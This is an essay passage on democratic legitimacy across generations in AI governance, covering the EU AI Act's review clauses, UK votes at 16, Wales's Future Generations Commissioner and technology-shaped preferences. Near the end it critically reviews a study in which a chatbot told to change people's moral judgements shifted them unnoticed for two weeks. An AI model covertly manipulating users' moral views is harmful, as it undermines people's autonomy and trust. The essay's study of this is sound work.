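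Harm can occur long before anyone reverses a decision. The Commission's incident review mentions an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and led to needless investigations. One member state wanted the high-risk list to include AI systems that help authorities grant driving and firearms licences. The Commission found little evidence to support this and promised to keep monitoring the issue. On the procedural view, this response is proper because the Commission gave its reasons and will look again. It is less satisfying on the view that everyone affected should have a say, since many of the people who will soon apply for a first driving licence are too young to vote.

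A law that permits embryo editing can be repealed as easily as any other, but the edits are harder to undo. Someone who carries an edited gene on both copies of a chromosome passes it on to every child. Jefferson's letter suggests a strict rule on embryo editing, because he allowed the living to govern "their own persons" as they please, and an embryo will become another person.

Madison's comparison of debits and advances is more permissive. Sparing a child a fatal disease is a very large advance, and it's hard to imagine a descendant objecting. The benefit of an edit for height or intelligence depends much more on what the child and its descendants come to value, so the living can't make that comparison for them. The American public draws a similar line between treating serious disease and making babies more attractive, though the distinction would be sound even if the public stopped drawing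 it. Embryo selection is less far-reaching, since it chooses among combinations of genes that the parents could have produced anyway, but it is just as permanent for the person born.

### Review clauses and sunset clauses

The AI Act's review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need amending. The Commission must also review other parts of the Act by August 2028 and the Act as a whole by August 2029, and repeat both reviews every four years. It must assess enforcement by August 2031.

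A sunset clause is stronger, because it ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The AI Act sets a similar time limit on the Commission's power to change some parts of the Act, including the high-risk list, through what EU law calls delegated acts. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time, but the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends.

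| Arrangement | When the question comes up | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson's proposal | Every 19 years | The law lapses |
| Ordinary law | Whenever someone raises it | The law continues |
| Review clause in the AI Act | Every year for the two lists, every four years for the whole Act | The law continues |
| Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act | Every five years from August 2024 | The powers continue |

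The deadline for opposing the first extension falls around the start of May 2029, and the next European elections will probably take place that June. Young Europeans who vote for the first time in 2029 would therefore miss the decision by a few weeks. Parliament or the Council can revoke the powers at any time, but relying on revocation puts the burden back on the people who want change, as Jefferson complained.

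The first annual review, in May 2026, found that it was too early to draw many conclusions. The bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk requirements had not started. The review did find a likely gap in the Act, which didn't ban AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. The Omnibus added both bans in July, and they took effect on 2 December. The review wasn't the only reason for this change, since negotiations on the Omnibus had been under way since November 2025. The same law postponed the high-risk requirements, so regular revision can also delay protections.

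Madison's objection to expiry dates applies to safety rules. If a rule on testing AI systems lapsed every five years, a company that disliked it would only need to block its renewal. But if a welfare office's authority to let an AI system decide claims lapsed every five years, the office would have to defend the system with evidence each time, and if the legislature deadlocked, people would decide claims again. It makes sense to choose the default so that inaction leads to the outcome that is easier to reverse, which means expiry dates for risky permissions and reviews for protections. At the rate people enter the American adult population, about 8% of adults would be new at each five-year renewal.

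### Votes at 16

In February 2026 the British government introduced the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age from 18 to 16 for all UK elections (Full Fact, *Is the government delivering on its pledge*). Many 16- and 17-year-olds in Scotland and Wales can already vote in elections to their own parliaments. The bill has passed the House of Commons. The Lords debated it in September (transcript linked in The Cambridge Town Owl, *The Representation of the People Bill*, 2026), and it was still in committee there on 24 November (BOVF, *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords*, 2026). The next general election is due by August 2029.

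Lowering the voting age to 16 would give young people very little extra power over AI policy. People aged 16 and 17 would make up about 3% of the electorate. Even if their views differed from everyone else's by 20 points and they voted at the same rate, they would shift the overall result by only about 0.6 points (0.03 × 20).

Youth turnout matters about as much as the voting age. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) cites survey figures in which 65.4% of people aged 18 to 24 said they voted in 2024, compared with 88.6% of those aged 66 and over. Self-reported figures overstate turnout, but if the gap is roughly right, closing it would add votes equal to about 2.3% of the adult population, since 18-to-24-year-olds are about a tenth of adults. Lowering the voting age would add about 2% if the new voters turned out at the same rate as 18-to-24-year-olds.

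The stronger case for lowering the voting age to 16 rests on who has a say rather than on outcomes. Supporters quoted in Dawn's *UK to lower voting age to 16 in general elections* warn that politics risks losing its legitimacy. Conservatives reply that 16-year-olds will still be too young to stand for election, buy alcohol or marry. The change would also leave younger children, such as ten-year-olds, without a vote.

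An amendment in the House of Lords' *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would require a referendum on lowering the voting age and let ministers decide, with Parliament's approval, who could vote in it. Letting 16-year-olds vote would presuppose the answer, but excluding them would deny a say to the people the question concerns. No vote can settle who is entitled to vote, which is Madison's puzzle about majority rule.

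### Guardians for people who can't vote

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Section 18 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires the Commissioner to act as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". To do this, the Commissioner only has to judge what future people are likely to need. That judgement is much easier to defend than a guess about their opinions, and the polls on AI show how badly wrong such guesses can be.

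Minnis's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2026) describes the powers of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years after consulting a committee of the Welsh parliament. The Commissioner can give advice, do research, review how public bodies take account of the long term, and make recommendations that those bodies must take "all reasonable steps" to follow, but has no power of veto. The Act covers 55 public bodies, so the Commissioner could question a council's plan to let AI assess care needs but has no such authority over the company that built the system. AI is one focus of the Commissioner's strategy for 2023 to 2030, according to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024).

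The EU is moving in a similar direction but with fewer formal mechanisms. More than a third of its member states mention future generations in their constitutions or have institutions to protect them. The new EU strategy includes a "youth check" on policy, which *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef* presents alongside a chair representing people who are unborn or too young to speak for themselves. Nobody can sit in the chair, so the people around it decide what it stands for. In the European Policy Centre's *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*, Micallef warns that young people are becoming a minority in an ageing Europe and that others may drown out their voices.

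### Can opinion that swings so fast be a guide?

Concern about AI among Americans under 30 rose 16 points between August 2024 and June 2026. A sceptic could argue that governments should give little weight to a generation's opinion if it may change within two years. If legitimacy depended on young people's support, the same law restricting AI might have seemed an imposition on them in 2024 and a response to their wishes in 2026.

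The swing in young people's opinion is a good argument against treating support as legitimacy, but not against listening to young people. The question in those polls was about how AI in daily life makes people feel, not what the law should be. The swing may also have been a reasonable reaction to changes in the technology and the job market. A government that ignored opinion whenever it moved would also ignore people who had good reasons to change their minds.

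Unstable public opinion is a reason to keep policy choices reversible, whichever way opinion leans. A government can't justify an unpopular policy by saying that the next generation will accept it, because generational turnover will probably shift concern by less than 3 points in ten years and nobody can predict how people will change their minds.

Citizens' assemblies try to get past quick reactions by giving randomly chosen people time to hear evidence and debate it. The European Commission used such a panel to develop its strategy on intergenerational fairness, though not on AI. Belgium held a 60-member assembly on AI in 2024. An assembly of 60 adults would include about a dozen people under 30 and no one from future generations. Members may reach conclusions that differ from public opinion because they have heard evidence the public has not. An assembly's authority therefore comes from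 its procedure, and a government that adopts its advice can't claim that the public agrees.

### Preferences that the technology has shaped

People who grow up with a technology may come to like it because they grew up with it. Suppose a government hands most welfare decisions to AI systems in 2030 against the wishes of most voters, and in 2055 most people approve. If the voters of 2055 have never dealt with a human official and get much of their political information from chatbots, their approval may be a result of the government's decision. In that case, defenders of the decision can't use that approval to justify it.

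*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that chatbots can shift moral views. The final sample was 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23, and 47 of them returned for a follow-up two weeks later. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot pushed ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up.

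| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

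The sample is very small, and the size of the effect depends on the comparison. The change within the strict group was very large, about 2 standard deviations after two weeks (the abstract gives 2.069 and the results section 2.269). In a direct comparison of the persuasive and neutral chatbots that combined both directions, the effect after two weeks was about 0.4 and only just statistically significant. The chatbot also always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme first answers tend to drift anyway, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Equal likeability ratings are also weak evidence that people didn't notice the persuasion, since they could have noticed it and not minded.

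The experiment shows that a chatbot built to change moral judgements can probably do so for at least two weeks. It doesn't show that ordinary chatbots do this, or that years of using them make people approve of AI. The possibility still matters when governments delegate public decisions to AI, because the company that supplies the AI system may also supply the chatbot that citizens ask about it.

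The best reply is that schools, religions and existing laws shape everyone's preferences, so if shaped preferences didn't count, nobody's would. Young people's worry about AI could also be a product of their upbringing, if years of warnings about social media taught them to distrust new technology. It would be unfair to discount only the approving answers.

How much approval counts depends on how people's preferences formed. It counts for more if people could see the alternative working, if those who profit from the technology didn't control what people heard about it, and if people would still approve after learning how they came to. The voters of 2055 could meet the first condition if people still decided claims in some offices, which is another reason to keep trained staff. Surveys could help with the last by telling people what influenced their views and then asking them again.

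IVF passes these tests fairly well. Most Americans who now approve of it were conceived without it, know people who had children in other ways, and can easily hear from its critics. Heritable changes to the mind would be much harder to judge. If parents could choose a child's temperament and picked an easily contented one, the child's later contentment would be part of what they chose, so it would not be evidence that they chose well. They could justify the decision only by the reasons they had at the time.
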